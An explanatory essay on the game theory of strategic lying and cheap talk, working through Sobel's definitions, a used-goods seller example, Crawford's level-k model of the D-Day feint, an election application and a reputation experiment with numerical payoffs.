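# Strategic lying between agents that do not model each other's propensity to deceive

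## What it means to lie to an agent that does not expect lies

A strategic lie is a claim that the speaker believes to be false and makes because they expect to gain from how the hearer will respond. For example, a seller might say that a broken machine works, or an army might build a dummy camp opposite a coast where it does not plan to land. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, both cases have the same two roles. A *sender* knows something and makes a claim about it, and a *receiver* hears the claim and takes an action that affects how both of them fare. Either can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists worked out the basic theory in the early 1980s, and laboratory experiments with people followed. More recently, researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI agents built from language models.

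Whether a lie benefits the sender depends a good deal on two rates. The *actual lying rate* is how often a sender with a reason to lie does so. The *assumed lying rate* is how often the receiver thinks such a sender lies. A receiver that assumes the correct rate can discount the sender's claims by the right amount. A receiver that assumes too low a rate, or has never considered that senders might lie, acts on claims it should doubt, and a sender that notices this can make money from it.

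### Lies, deception and damage

Everyday speech runs lying and deceiving together. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, pulls them apart, and adds a third notion, damage.

A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. This definition requires only a shared language. It doesn't depend on how the listener will take the statement or whether the speaker hoped to mislead. Several philosophers also require an intention to deceive, and ordinary usage gives them some support. Sobel cites a study in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight short stories. The stories varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief had the largest effect.

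*Deception* needs a model of the listener. A message is deceptive if, on the sender's own view of how the receiver interprets messages, it leaves the receiver with worse beliefs than some other message the sender could have sent. "Worse" has an exact sense here. Write θ for the true state of affairs, m for the message and n for the alternative. Then m is deceptive if the receiver's beliefs after m are a mixture of its beliefs after n and some belief that rules the truth out altogether:

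beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief giving θ no chance), with p below 1.

The definition also requires that the receiver still consider θ possible after n. With only two states, it reduces to the condition that the receiver assigns the truth a lower probability after m than it would have after n. This compares m with another available message, not with the receiver's earlier beliefs, so a partial disclosure that makes those beliefs more accurate can still be deceptive if the sender could credibly have disclosed everything. No message can deceive a receiver that ignores messages, because every message leaves it with the same beliefs.

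A message does *damage* if a different message would have led the receiver to a decision that was better for it in the actual situation.

The three notions often do not coincide. When referees inflate their praise and everyone who reads references knows by how much, the referees are lying but deceive nobody. Sobel gives this as a case of "puffery". Deception without a lie is also possible. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, a set of lecture slides, retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on Huarong Road and lights campfires there, which honestly signal where the ambush is. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses Huarong Road and walks into the ambush. The truthful signal deceived him because he assumed too high a rate of lying.

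A *credulous receiver* is a simpler case. It takes every message literally, so its assumed lying rate is zero, and any lie leaves it certain of something false. Sobel proves that the lie also does damage if the false belief changes which action looks best to the receiver.

### A seller, a buyer and the word "sound"

A small example shows how much an unsuspecting receiver can lose, and to whom. Suppose that 40% of the goods in a market are sound and the rest are faulty. A sound item is worth 100 to the buyer, a faulty one is worth nothing, and the price is 50. The seller knows which kind it has and bears no costs, so it earns 50 from any sale. The buyer cannot inspect the item before paying and has only the seller's word that it is "sound" or "faulty". Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages like this, which are free to send, not binding, and impossible to check before the receiver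 acts.

When the seller is honest and the buyer is credulous, a sale takes place in the 40% of encounters in which the item is sound. The buyer gains 50 from each sale, or 20 per encounter on average, and the seller also averages 20 per encounter.

If the seller says "sound" every time, the credulous buyer always buys, paying 50 for goods worth 40 on average. It loses an average of 10 per encounter, whereas it would gain 20 if the seller were honest. The seller's average payoff rises from 20 to 50. In Sobel's terms, calling a faulty item "sound" here is a lie and a deception, and it is also damaging because the buyer would have kept its 50 if the seller had said "faulty".

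The buyer need not be credulous for this to work. Let q be its assumed lying rate, that is, the share of faulty items it expects the seller to call sound. Out of 100 items the buyer expects to hear "sound" about the 40 that are sound and about 60q of the 60 that are faulty. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that an item described as sound really is so comes to

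0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q).

Buying is worthwhile when 100 times this chance exceeds the price of 50, which means the chance must exceed one half. This holds when 0.4 > 0.6q, or q < 2/3. A buyer who thinks that sellers lie about half of their faulty goods puts the chance at 57%, expects to gain 5 per encounter, and keeps buying. If the seller in fact lies every time, this fairly suspicious buyer loses the same 10 as the credulous one. The seller therefore profits from lying to any buyer whose estimate of q is below two thirds, even one who expects some lies.

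The actual lying rate, r, has the same break-even point. As long as the buyer trusts the seller's word, the buyer averages 20 − 30r per encounter and the seller averages 20 + 30r.

| What happens | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller honest, buyer believes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Seller lies about half its faulty goods, buyer believes | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Seller always says "sound", buyer believes | −10 | 50 | 40 |
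| Buyer ignores what the seller says | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While buyers believe the seller, lies only move money from buyers to the seller. All the sound goods still reach someone who values them, and the faulty ones are worth nothing to anyone, so the total gain is 40 whatever the seller says. Once buyers put the lying rate above two thirds, they no longer think an item described as sound is worth its price. They won't buy an item they know nothing about either, because it is worth 40 on average and costs 50. Trade then stops, and the total gain falls from 40 to zero. An honest seller in the same market also earns nothing, because it can't show buyers that the goods it describes as sound really are.

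### Four ways to lack a model of another's lying

Receivers can have a low q for quite different reasons. The reason doesn't change the calculation, but it affects what might correct their mistake.

The simplest case is a receiver that takes words literally. It may know that sellers earn money from sales, but it does not use that knowledge when judging how much evidence a seller's word "sound" provides.

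Another kind of receiver reasons properly about the sender's motives but is wrong about what they are. Suppose the buyer believes that the seller is a disinterested adviser, or that some share of sellers are honest and the rest always lie. The lying rate it assumes is then the share of sellers it believes are liars, so it buys if it thinks more than one seller in three is honest. In several economic models, the receiver is unsure of the sender's motives. In one by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, which Sobel describes, some senders share the receiver's interests while others want to push its decision upwards. The well-meaning senders make everyone's messages more credible, which gives the biased ones more room to deceive.

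A receiver can know how often a sender lies on average and still be deceived, if it applies that average to cases where the sender lies more often. Suppose a seller deals in nine small lots for each large one, and lies about faulty lots when they are large but not when they are small. Across all its faulty lots, it lies one time in ten. A buyer who knows only that figure will put the chance that a lot described as "sound" really is sound at 87%, even for large lots, where the correct figure is 40%. The buyer doesn't realise that the seller's honesty depends on what it stands to gain. Sobel discusses a similar game, due to David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel, in which one player cannot distinguish an opponent's early behaviour from its late behaviour, and the opponent uses its first move to create a false expectation about its second.

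The fourth receiver has never conceived that the sender might lie. On a first meeting it behaves exactly like the literal-minded one, but bad experience cannot make it suspect a lie, because lying is not among the explanations it can consider and Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on an online forum, illustrates this with invented species based on real fireflies. A firefly approaches an unfamiliar patch of forest, which holds a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. Until now only mates have flashed the mating signal, so a flash lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to zero, and the first predator to imitate the signal catches its prey easily. If the prey population later adapts, its response to the signal allows for deception, and the same flash comes to mean a mate with probability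 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Natural selection makes this correction in the population over generations and does not help the individual that was eaten.

In the essay's firefly example, the predator's flash works only because mates have given it a meaning. The essay concludes that a lie depends on an established convention and weakens that convention as it spreads. The same applies to the seller's use of "sound".

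A lie can still work on a receiver who expects the right amount of lying. A reader's comment under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example. Suppose 49% of people are good and truthful, 49% are bad and truthful, and 2% are bad liars. If a stranger answers "yes" to "are you good?", the probability that the stranger is good rightly rises from 49% to 96%. If the stranger is one of the liars, the lie has worked on someone with no mistaken beliefs about people in general. Individual liars can succeed this way as long as liars are scarce, but a receiver loses systematically, as the buyer does when every seller lies, only if its estimate of how often others lie is wrong.

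### How an agent can lie and still believe others

An agent can lie without expecting lies from others, because lying and believing draw on two separate models. The agent needs a model of how listeners respond to choose its own messages, and a model of how speakers choose theirs to judge the messages it receives. Its own lying is evidence that agents lie, but it may not use that evidence when it models other speakers.

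In research on *level-k reasoning*, a player starts from a picture of a naive player and takes a small number of steps from there, each the best reply to the player one step below, rather than working out a complete theory of everyone's behaviour. Crawford argues that when people hear a message, even from an enemy, they first work out what it literally means and only then consider the speaker's incentives. He therefore takes the naive sender to be truthful and the naive receiver to be credulous. An agent that takes just one step lies as a sender, because it assumes the listener will believe everything. As a receiver, the same agent does the same amount of thinking but believes what it hears, because it assumes the speaker is truthful. To become suspicious, it would have to take one more step and treat the speaker as someone who is also replying to a credulous listener.

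The seller from the example could thus spend all day calling faulty goods sound, then buy a faulty machine because another seller said it was sound. Its reasoning is consistent but stops before considering that other sellers may lie too. Farrell and Rabin (1996) note in *Cheap Talk* that people do not seem to lie, or to question each other's statements, as much as game theory suggests they should.

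### What cheap talk can achieve when nobody is mistaken

Measuring how much of the gain from a lie comes from the receiver's error requires knowing what would happen without the error. The usual benchmark is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player correctly anticipates the others' strategies and does as well as possible against them.

In the seller's market, the benchmark has no equilibrium in which trade takes place. Suppose buyers were more willing to buy after hearing "sound" than after hearing "faulty". Then every seller would say "sound", regardless of what it was selling, since a sale brings in 50 either way. Buyers would learn nothing from the word, so they would keep their initial estimate of 40% and refuse to pay 50. The same reasoning applies to any other words sellers might use.

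Both sides would do better if the seller could commit to lying about only 60% of its faulty goods. Buyers who knew this would still buy after hearing "sound", and on average the seller would earn 38 and the buyer 2. But the seller's messages are cheap talk, and nothing holds it to that rate. Lying about a faulty item earns it 50 and telling the truth earns nothing, so its lying rate rises from 60% to 100%.

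Sobel (2007) states in *Signaling Games* that if all senders, whatever they privately know, rank the receiver's possible actions in the same order, then (ties aside) cheap talk cannot change what the receiver does in equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a firm that wants to put an able applicant in a demanding job and a less able one in an easy job. If the applicant would also be happiest in the job that suits her, she can tell the firm how able she is, and it has reason to believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, her claim to be able is no evidence that she is.

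Honest trade would benefit both the seller and the buyer, but talk fails between them because the seller wants the same thing whatever the truth is. In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk fails for a simpler reason. Crawford argues that an informative message would let the receiver choose better, which would leave the sender worse off, so the sender would do better to make the message uninformative.

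Economists call an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them *babbling*. Every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium has one of this kind, even when both sides want exactly the same thing, because senders have no reason to speak sensibly if they will be ignored, and receivers have no reason to listen to uninformative messages. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for players who share interests and a language. They argue that people start with the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

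Most real conversations fall between full agreement and full conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard result for this middle ground. In its model, the sender knows a number, the receiver wants its decision to match that number, and the sender wants the decision to be somewhat higher. The sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because if the receiver subtracts a fixed amount from every claim, the sender adds the same amount to compensate, and both the exaggeration and the discount keep growing. The sender can still be credible by dividing the possible numbers into intervals and revealing only which interval contains the true one.

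An example shows why the sender tells the truth despite wanting to exaggerate. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the decision and the one it wants, and the sender wants a decision 0.1 above the truth. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver responds to each with the middle of its interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is 0.25, the sender wants a decision of 0.35. Saying "low" gives a decision 0.20 too low, while saying "high" gives one 0.30 too high, so the sender truthfully says "low". The sender would still like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is too large. At exactly 0.3, the two messages are equally good for the sender.

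How much gets through depends on how far apart the two sides are. With a bias of 0.05 three messages are possible, and from 0.25 upwards only babbling remains. Crawford and Sobel show under fairly general assumptions that closer preferences allow more informative talk. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist, confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.)

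It is hard to say whether anyone is lying in these equilibria. Sobel points out that one can always read the messages as truthful but incomplete reports, such as "the number is below 0.3", and that in any equilibrium where talk has some effect, one can also swap the labels so that every sender states a falsehood which the receiver decodes correctly. The freedom to lie also doesn't help senders as a group. In the leading versions of the model, both sides would be better off on average if the receiver knew the truth. The same is true in the seller's market, where sellers make 20 per encounter when everyone is honest and nothing once buyers have learned to expect the worst.

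### Why real lies succeed anyway

Lies to enemies have often worked, even though on this account the enemy should ignore them. In 1944 the Allies placed a dummy invasion force in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans over-defended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford, who uses the case as his main example, admits that the real events were far more complicated, but the puzzle does not depend on the details. The dummy army was close to cheap talk between opponents in a nearly zero-sum game, and it still changed what the Germans did.

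He adds a case from finance, where interests partly overlap. The US securities regulator alleged that Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch during the internet-stock boom, kept up a favourable public rating of the marketing firm LifeMinders while criticising its stock in private e-mails to colleagues. Investors wanted good advice, and Merrill Lynch wanted LifeMinders' business. Equilibrium theory allows for vague but honest-enough ratings in that setting, but it does not explain why investors who knew of the conflict of interest would be systematically misled.

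Equilibrium assumes that each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and that its beliefs about the other players are correct. Only the second assumption has to fail for lying to be profitable. The buyer who estimates the lying rate at one half, but meets sellers who always lie, loses 10 per encounter despite applying Bayes' rule correctly.

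## Crawford's model: lying to opponents who reason only a few steps ahead

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, drops the requirement of correct beliefs for some players but not others. His model covers a single encounter between enemies, and he built it around two puzzles from the Normandy landings of 1944. One is why the Germans paid attention to a dummy army that the Allies had every reason to fake. The other is why the Allies feigned an attack on Calais and landed in Normandy, when Calais was closer to England and the better place for a surprise landing. If they expected the Germans to fall for a false signal, they could have feigned an attack on Normandy and landed at Calais.

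### The game and its benchmark

The Allies choose which coast to attack and the Germans choose which coast to defend, without seeing each other's choice. An attack on a defended coast gains nothing. An attack on an undefended coast gains 1 at Normandy and *a* at Calais, where *a* is greater than 1. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

| Allies' gain (and Germans' loss) | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
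|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Before either side chooses, the Allies send a free, non-binding message about where they will attack, either "Calais" or "Normandy". They can therefore lie about their own next move, whereas the seller who called a machine sound lied about a hidden fact.

If everyone is fully rational and knows that everyone else is, the message carries no information, as in any zero-sum game with cheap talk, and each side has to be unpredictable. If the Germans defend Normandy with probability q, the Allies' average payoff is aq from attacking Calais and 1 − q from attacking Normandy. These are equal when q = 1/(1 + a). By the same calculation for the Germans, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a). The Allies' average payoff is then a/(1 + a). With a = 1.4, the value in Crawford's illustrations, they attack Calais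 42% of the time and average 0.583.

The Allies attack Calais less than half the time, which seems odd because it is the better target. Crawford (2005) explains in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* that if the Allies favoured Calais and the Germans could predict this, the Germans would defend it.

Hendricks and McAfee had tried to explain the Normandy deception without giving up equilibrium. In their model, as described in Crawford's 2001 slides for *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, the attacker divides a fixed force between two sites and the defender sees only a noisy signal of the division. In equilibrium the attacker sometimes places troops where it will not attack, and this sometimes fools the defender. Crawford has three objections. Inflatable tanks cost very little, so using them is more like talking than like diverting half an army. The model's two sites are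 interchangeable, so it cannot explain why the feint was at Calais and not at Normandy. Its equilibrium also requires both sides' random choices to be finely balanced, and opponents who meet only once, in a situation new to both, could hardly be sure they were both playing that equilibrium.

### The ladder of suspicion

Crawford instead models some players as level-k reasoners, with the truthful sender and the credulous receiver at the lowest level.

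| Step | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Says "Calais", attacks Calais | Believes the message |
| 1 | Expects belief: says "Normandy", attacks Calais | Expects a lie: does the opposite of believing |
| 2 | Expects inversion: says "Calais", attacks Calais | Expects the truth: believes |
| 3 | Expects belief: says "Normandy", attacks Calais | Expects a lie: inverts |

The pattern repeats however many steps the players reason, so a sender either tells the truth or lies, and a receiver either believes the message or inverts it by defending the coast that the message did not name. Crawford therefore sorts the limited reasoners into *truth-tellers* and *liars* among senders, and *believers* and *inverters* among receivers. He calls them "Mortal" types. Here, "naive" refers to these types, though a sender at step 3 is not naive in the everyday sense. Believers are not all credulous either,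 since a receiver at step 2 believes the message because it suspects a double bluff.

All the naive senders attack Calais. Those at step 1 or above expect their message to draw the Germans to the wrong coast, so they choose Calais, the more valuable target.

The model also includes *sophisticated* players, who know the payoffs and how common each type is, but not which type they are facing. They choose their best strategy given the naive players' fixed habits and given that other sophisticated players are doing the same.

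### Why the message begins to matter

When some players are naive, the game between a sophisticated sender and a sophisticated receiver is no longer zero-sum, because the sender can gain from naive receivers without harming the sophisticated one. The message is also no longer empty, because naive receivers believe it and act on it.

Sophisticated receivers also respond to the message "Calais", but they treat it as evidence about who sent it, not just as a claim about where the attack will come. Liars say "Normandy" and truth-tellers say "Calais", so the sender must be a truth-teller or another sophisticated player.

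Suppose that a = 1.4 and that half of all receivers are believers, 20% are inverters and 30% are sophisticated. Among senders, 40% are truth-tellers, 40% are liars and 20% are sophisticated. If sophisticated receivers always defend Calais, a sophisticated sender has these options:

| Plan | Receivers it catches on the wrong coast | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Calais", attack Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80 |
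| Say "Normandy", attack Calais | Believers | 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Say "Normandy", attack Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.50 |
| Say "Calais", attack Calais | Inverters | 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 |

The historical plan has the highest average payoff of the four, above the 0.583 that the Allies would average in the game without messages. The reverse lie gains more from each believer but fools nobody else.

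A sophisticated receiver knows that a sophisticated sender who says "Calais" will attack Normandy, but it still defends Calais. Of the senders who say "Calais", two thirds are truth-tellers who will attack Calais and one third are sophisticated senders who will attack Normandy. If the receiver defends Calais, it loses 1 with probability 1/3, an expected loss of 0.33. If it defends Normandy, it loses 1.4 with probability 2/3, an expected loss of 0.93. A sender who says "Normandy" must be a liar who will attack Calais, so the receiver defends Calais in that case too and loses nothing.

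So the sophisticated receiver sometimes defends the wrong beach even though its beliefs are correct. Crawford puts "fooled" in quotation marks when describing this player. It accepts the smaller loss because it can't tell the two kinds of sender apart. A believer who hears "Calais" also defends Calais, so a better model of how often senders lie would not save the believer from this attack. Believing the message hurts it only when it hears "Normandy", because it then defends Normandy while the liar who sent the message lands at Calais.

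### When the lie reverses

A sophisticated sender first picks the message that misleads whichever naive receivers are more common, then picks which coast to attack. When believers are more common, attacking Calais wins a from each believer, while attacking Normandy wins 1 from each believer and 1 from each sophisticated receiver. Crawford's conditions follow from this comparison and the requirement that sophisticated receivers want to keep defending Calais.

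| More common naive receivers | Condition on the shares of each type | Sophisticated sender's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | a × believers + inverters < 1, and sophisticated senders < a × truth-tellers | Say "Calais", attack Normandy |
| Believers | a × believers + inverters > 1 | Say "Normandy", attack Calais |
| Inverters | a × inverters + believers < 1, and sophisticated senders < a × liars | Say "Normandy", attack Normandy |
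| Inverters | a × inverters + believers > 1 | Say "Calais", attack Calais |

In all four cases a sophisticated receiver defends Calais whatever message it hears. (Crawford divides the cases further by whether certain shares exceed 1/(1 + a), but in these equilibria the division affects only what a sophisticated sender would do after a message it never sends.) Sophisticated senders have to randomise when they are too common for either Normandy plan to hold in equilibrium.

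In the example, 1.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is less than 1, and 20% of senders are sophisticated, well below 1.4 × 40% = 56%. The Allies therefore feint at Calais.

If believers rise to 70% of receivers, with 10% inverters and 20% sophisticated, the sum becomes 1.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.08. Because this is above 1, the sender now does better by saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais. That plan has an expected payoff of 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, compared with 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90 for the historical plan. The larger gain from deceiving believers at Calais outweighs the loss of any gain from the sophisticated receivers, who defend Calais and lose nothing.

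Announcing Normandy and attacking there corresponds to Kongming's plan on the Huarong Road. Cao Cao was an inverter, so Kongming deceived him by telling the truth. Like the Allies, Kongming won in the less rewarding place, since both generals preferred the other road.

In general, a sophisticated sender never beats a sophisticated receiver at Calais unless one of them is randomising. Crawford's later lectures summarise the result too strongly. In his 2005 slides, he says that no equilibrium without randomising has sophisticated Allies feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais, and in 2019 he repeated that no "sensible" equilibrium has them trying for the better prize. But his 2001 conditions allow such an equilibrium, and the example with 70% believers is one, because no player there can gain by changing its plan.

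### Who pays for the lies

The two worked examples give each type the following averages. The last column shows what happens when sophisticated players are common on both sides.

| Player | 50% believers: feint at Calais | 70% believers: feint at Normandy | Sophisticated players common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling sender | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.583 |
| Lying sender | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.583 |
| Sophisticated sender | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.583 |
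| Believer | −0.76 | −0.84 | −0.583 |
| Inverter | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.583 |
| Sophisticated receiver | −0.20 | 0 | −0.583 |

Believers do worst while sophisticated players are scarce. Truth-tellers also do badly, because they attack Calais after announcing it and only inverters leave it undefended. Inverters lose slightly less than the benchmark of 0.583, because the lies in these examples are aimed at believers. When the lie reverses, a sophisticated sender does exactly what a liar does and earns the same payoff.

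Once sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, they randomise so that no player can exploit another. Suppose 80% of each side are sophisticated and the rest divide equally between the two naive kinds. The naive senders all attack Calais. If sophisticated senders also attacked Calais at the standard rate of 42%, the total would be too high, and every sophisticated receiver would defend Calais. So the sophisticated senders cut their own rate to about 27%, which returns the overall rate to 42%. Sophisticated receivers make the matching adjustment to offset the believers and inverters on their side. A believer then loses 0.583 on average whichever coast it defends, the same as everyone else, even though its reasoning has not improved. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* states in its abstract that rational players' strategies "protect all players from exploitation".

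This protection is a by-product of sophisticated senders and sophisticated receivers guarding against one another, so having many sophisticated receivers is not enough to help believers. As long as the Allies feint at Calais, a believer's average loss is a × (share of liars) + (share of sophisticated senders), which does not depend on the number of sophisticated receivers.

Crawford suggests that populations might drift towards the protected state, though he does not model the process. Sophisticated players do at least as well as naive ones, so if successful ways of thinking spread, sophistication should become more common until it no longer gives an advantage. Naive players could then survive indefinitely alongside sophisticated ones. If careful reasoning takes effort, the drift would stop earlier and some exploitation would remain. In his 2005 slides, Crawford calls it "not that plausible"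 that sophisticated players were common on both sides in a case like D-Day.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The sophisticated receiver defends Calais because every naive sender attacks there. Liars attack Calais because they expect the Germans to defend Normandy. Truth-tellers have no such reason. If they expect the receiver to believe them, they expect to win nothing at either coast, and the model simply assigns them to Calais. Suppose instead that some truth-tellers announce and attack Normandy. With the shares of the first example, a sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" still prefers to defend Calais as long as more than 36% of truth-tellers choose Calais. The trick can therefore still work when many truth-tellers choose Normandy, but if nearly all of them did, a receiver who heard "Calais" could tell that the sender was sophisticated, and the trick would fail.

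Sophisticated players must also know how common each type is. Crawford argues that they could learn this from many loosely similar conflicts, and that where nobody randomises they can find their strategies in at most three steps of eliminating bad options. Some mistakes about how common the types are reduce the payoff only a little. A sender who prepares for 50% believers and meets 70% earns 0.90 instead of a possible 0.98. Confusing believers with inverters reduces it much more. If half the receivers are inverters and only 20% are believers, feinting at Calais and attacking Normandy earns 0.50, which is less than the Allies would average with no message, while truthfully announcing Normandy would earn 0.80.

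The larger difficulty concerns how many sophisticated receivers the historical pattern needs. Because the three receiver shares add up to one, the condition "a × believers + inverters < 1" is the same as

sophisticated receivers > (a − 1) × believers.

Moving the attack from Calais to Normandy loses a − 1 on each believer and gains 1 on each sophisticated receiver, so the move is worthwhile only if there are enough sophisticated receivers to offset the loss. If there are hardly any, the Allies should feint at Normandy. But Crawford's 2005 slides describe sophisticated players as "interesting but rare", and in guessing experiments he ran with Miguel Costa-Gomes, at most one of the 52 subjects whose reasoning they could reliably identify was sophisticated.

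In his own illustration, Crawford takes a = 1.4, three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller. The feint at Calais then requires believers to make up less than 58% of receivers and sophisticated senders less than 26% of senders, and he regards both ranges as plausible. Since inverters are a third as common as believers, the first condition means that sophisticated receivers must exceed 23%. Crawford wants an explanation that does not make one army cleverer than the other. If both sides are equally sophisticated, both conditions hold only when the sophisticated share is between 23% and 26%. Above that range the sophisticated senders randomise, and the historical outcome is only one of several possibilities. Making the two coasts more alike widens the range, which runs from 7% to 22% at a = 1.1. Military staffs with months to prepare may also contain more sophisticated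 reasoners than a room of students. Still, the model explains D-Day only when the number of sophisticated players is moderate, although the later lectures present it as doing so whenever they are rare.

The literal starting point also matters. In most level-k research, the imagined player at the lowest level chooses at random. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) makes this assumption and describes it as common. Crawford accepts random choice for games without messages and uses a literal starting point only when there is a message to interpret. He describes the evidence for doing so as limited.

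With a random starting point and no message, the same game can already produce the D-Day outcome. Against random opponents, the Allies and Germans at step 1 both pick Calais, the Allies because they gain more by winning there and the Germans because they lose more by losing there. At step 2 the Allies expect defenders at Calais and attack Normandy, while the Germans still defend Calais. In Crawford's 2005 slides on this version, the Allies land at Normandy undefended whenever they are at step 2 or 3 and the Germans are at step 1 or 2. This happens without the dummy army, so D-Day alone cannot show that the lie caused the outcome. Kongming's story fits the literal ladder better, because in the novel both generals explain their choices by how an enemy would interpret the fires.

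Some economists object that a modeller who can choose the starting point to suit each game can fit almost anything. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey, answers a version of this objection for hide-and-seek games with labelled boxes. It points out that the starting point in these games affects predictions only through the best replies it produces, so adapting it adds a single binary choice. Researchers can also test the model by carrying estimates from one game to another. When they did this for a related card game, the model still matched the players' early choices.

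That survey's estimates for the hide-and-seek games put nobody at step 0. Whether this removes the credulous receivers from Crawford's model depends on how steps are counted. Crawford puts a credulous receiver at step 0, but such a receiver is also making the best reply to a truthful sender, which can be counted as one step. If most people take one step in this second sense, there are many believers. If most are at step 1 in Crawford's numbering, inverters outnumber believers and the sophisticated sender should tell the truth.

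Finally, the players meet only once, so naive players never learn. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) examines an opponent that does learn, but only by counting the other player's past actions and using those counts to predict the next one. This allows another kind of deception, like that of a pool shark who deliberately loses low-stakes games until the opponent is willing to bet real money, and then plays properly.

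### An electorate as the receiver

Landi and Colucci (2008), in *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-Receiver Games*, apply Crawford's types to a sender who faces a whole population and needs to mislead only a majority of it. Their example is the video Osama bin Laden released the weekend before the 2004 US presidential election. They read it as opposing George W. Bush and so, in effect, endorsing John Kerry. Several commentators, and Kerry himself, thought it helped Bush.

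In the model, the sender knows something that the voters don't. In Landi and Colucci's story, this is whether bin Laden is healthy enough to organise another attack soon. If he is, voters are better off with Bush and bin Laden prefers Kerry. If he isn't, the reverse is true. Landi and Colucci concentrate on a close election, where voters without further information would be indifferent between the candidates. If everyone is fully rational, voters learn nothing from the tape.

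Under majority rule, a sender who fools 51% of an electorate gets everything, whereas a sender who fools half the receivers in Crawford's game gets half the prize on average. Landi and Colucci find that a sophisticated sender gets its preferred outcome, whatever the truth is, in every equilibrium where players don't randomise. If one naive type makes up more than half of the voters, the sender chooses the message that misleads them. If no naive type has a majority among voters but more than half of all senders are truth-tellers, sophisticated voters are right to believe what they hear, and the sophisticated sender lies.

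Suppose that 60% of senders are truth-tellers, 20% are liars and 20% are sophisticated, while 30% of voters are believers, 30% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated. Sophisticated voters know that the message will be false 40% of the time. They therefore join the believers in following it, which makes 70% of voters, and the sophisticated sender wins by lying. If liars were in the majority, sophisticated voters would invert messages and the sophisticated sender would win by telling the truth. In both cases, the sophisticated sender copies the less common kind of naive sender. Its advantage disappears only when no naive type, among either senders or voters, exceeds one half. Sophisticated players then randomise and voters split evenly on average, so the outcome is uncertain.

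In another version of the model, the sender's interests sometimes coincide with the voters'. If conflict remains more likely than agreement, the same four equilibria appear, under the same one-half thresholds. The sender still gets its way, which also benefits the voters when their interests coincide. If agreement is more likely, the sophisticated sender again gets its preferred outcome in every equilibrium where no player randomises.

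This explanation of the 2004 election is hard to test. Landi and Colucci acknowledge that it depends on how far the electorate departs from full rationality, and they have no measurements of how many voters were believers or inverters. They leave readers to decide whether their conclusion sounds like a conspiracy theory. Outsiders also could not observe which candidate bin Laden preferred, and in the model a sophisticated sender gets its preferred result by telling the truth in some populations and by lying in others. Either a Bush or a Kerry victory could therefore count as his success.

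## Receivers with a coarse or mistaken picture of the sender

Crawford's believers and inverters lose because they follow fixed habits. A receiver that uses its evidence exactly as probability theory requires can also lose if it starts from a wrong or simplified picture of the sender. The natural comparison is with a receiver whose picture is right.

### Friends and enemies

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a receiver who must repeatedly decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the receiver's. An enemy can gain by telling the truth at first, because each accurate report makes it look more like a friend. Once enough is at stake, it exploits that trust by lying.

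In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) give a numerical version designed for the laboratory. The game has twenty rounds. In each, the sender sees which of two equally likely states, 0 or 1, holds and reports one of them. The receiver then chooses a number between 0 and 1, earns more the closer that number is to the true state, and afterwards learns whether the report was true. The receiver does best by moving away from the reported state by exactly the probability it assigns to a lie. One sender in five is a friend, who always tells the truth. The rest are enemies, who earn the square of the receiver's error. If a receiver assigns a probability of 0.4 to a lie and responds optimally, an enemy earns 0.36 by lying and 0.16 by telling the truth. Round five counts five times as much as any other.

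Enemies cannot all follow the seemingly obvious plan of waiting until round five to lie. If they did, a receiver who understood this would put the probability of a lie in round five at 80%, and an enemy would earn only 0.2 over the first five rounds. An enemy who instead lied in round one, when the receiver did not expect it, would earn 3.

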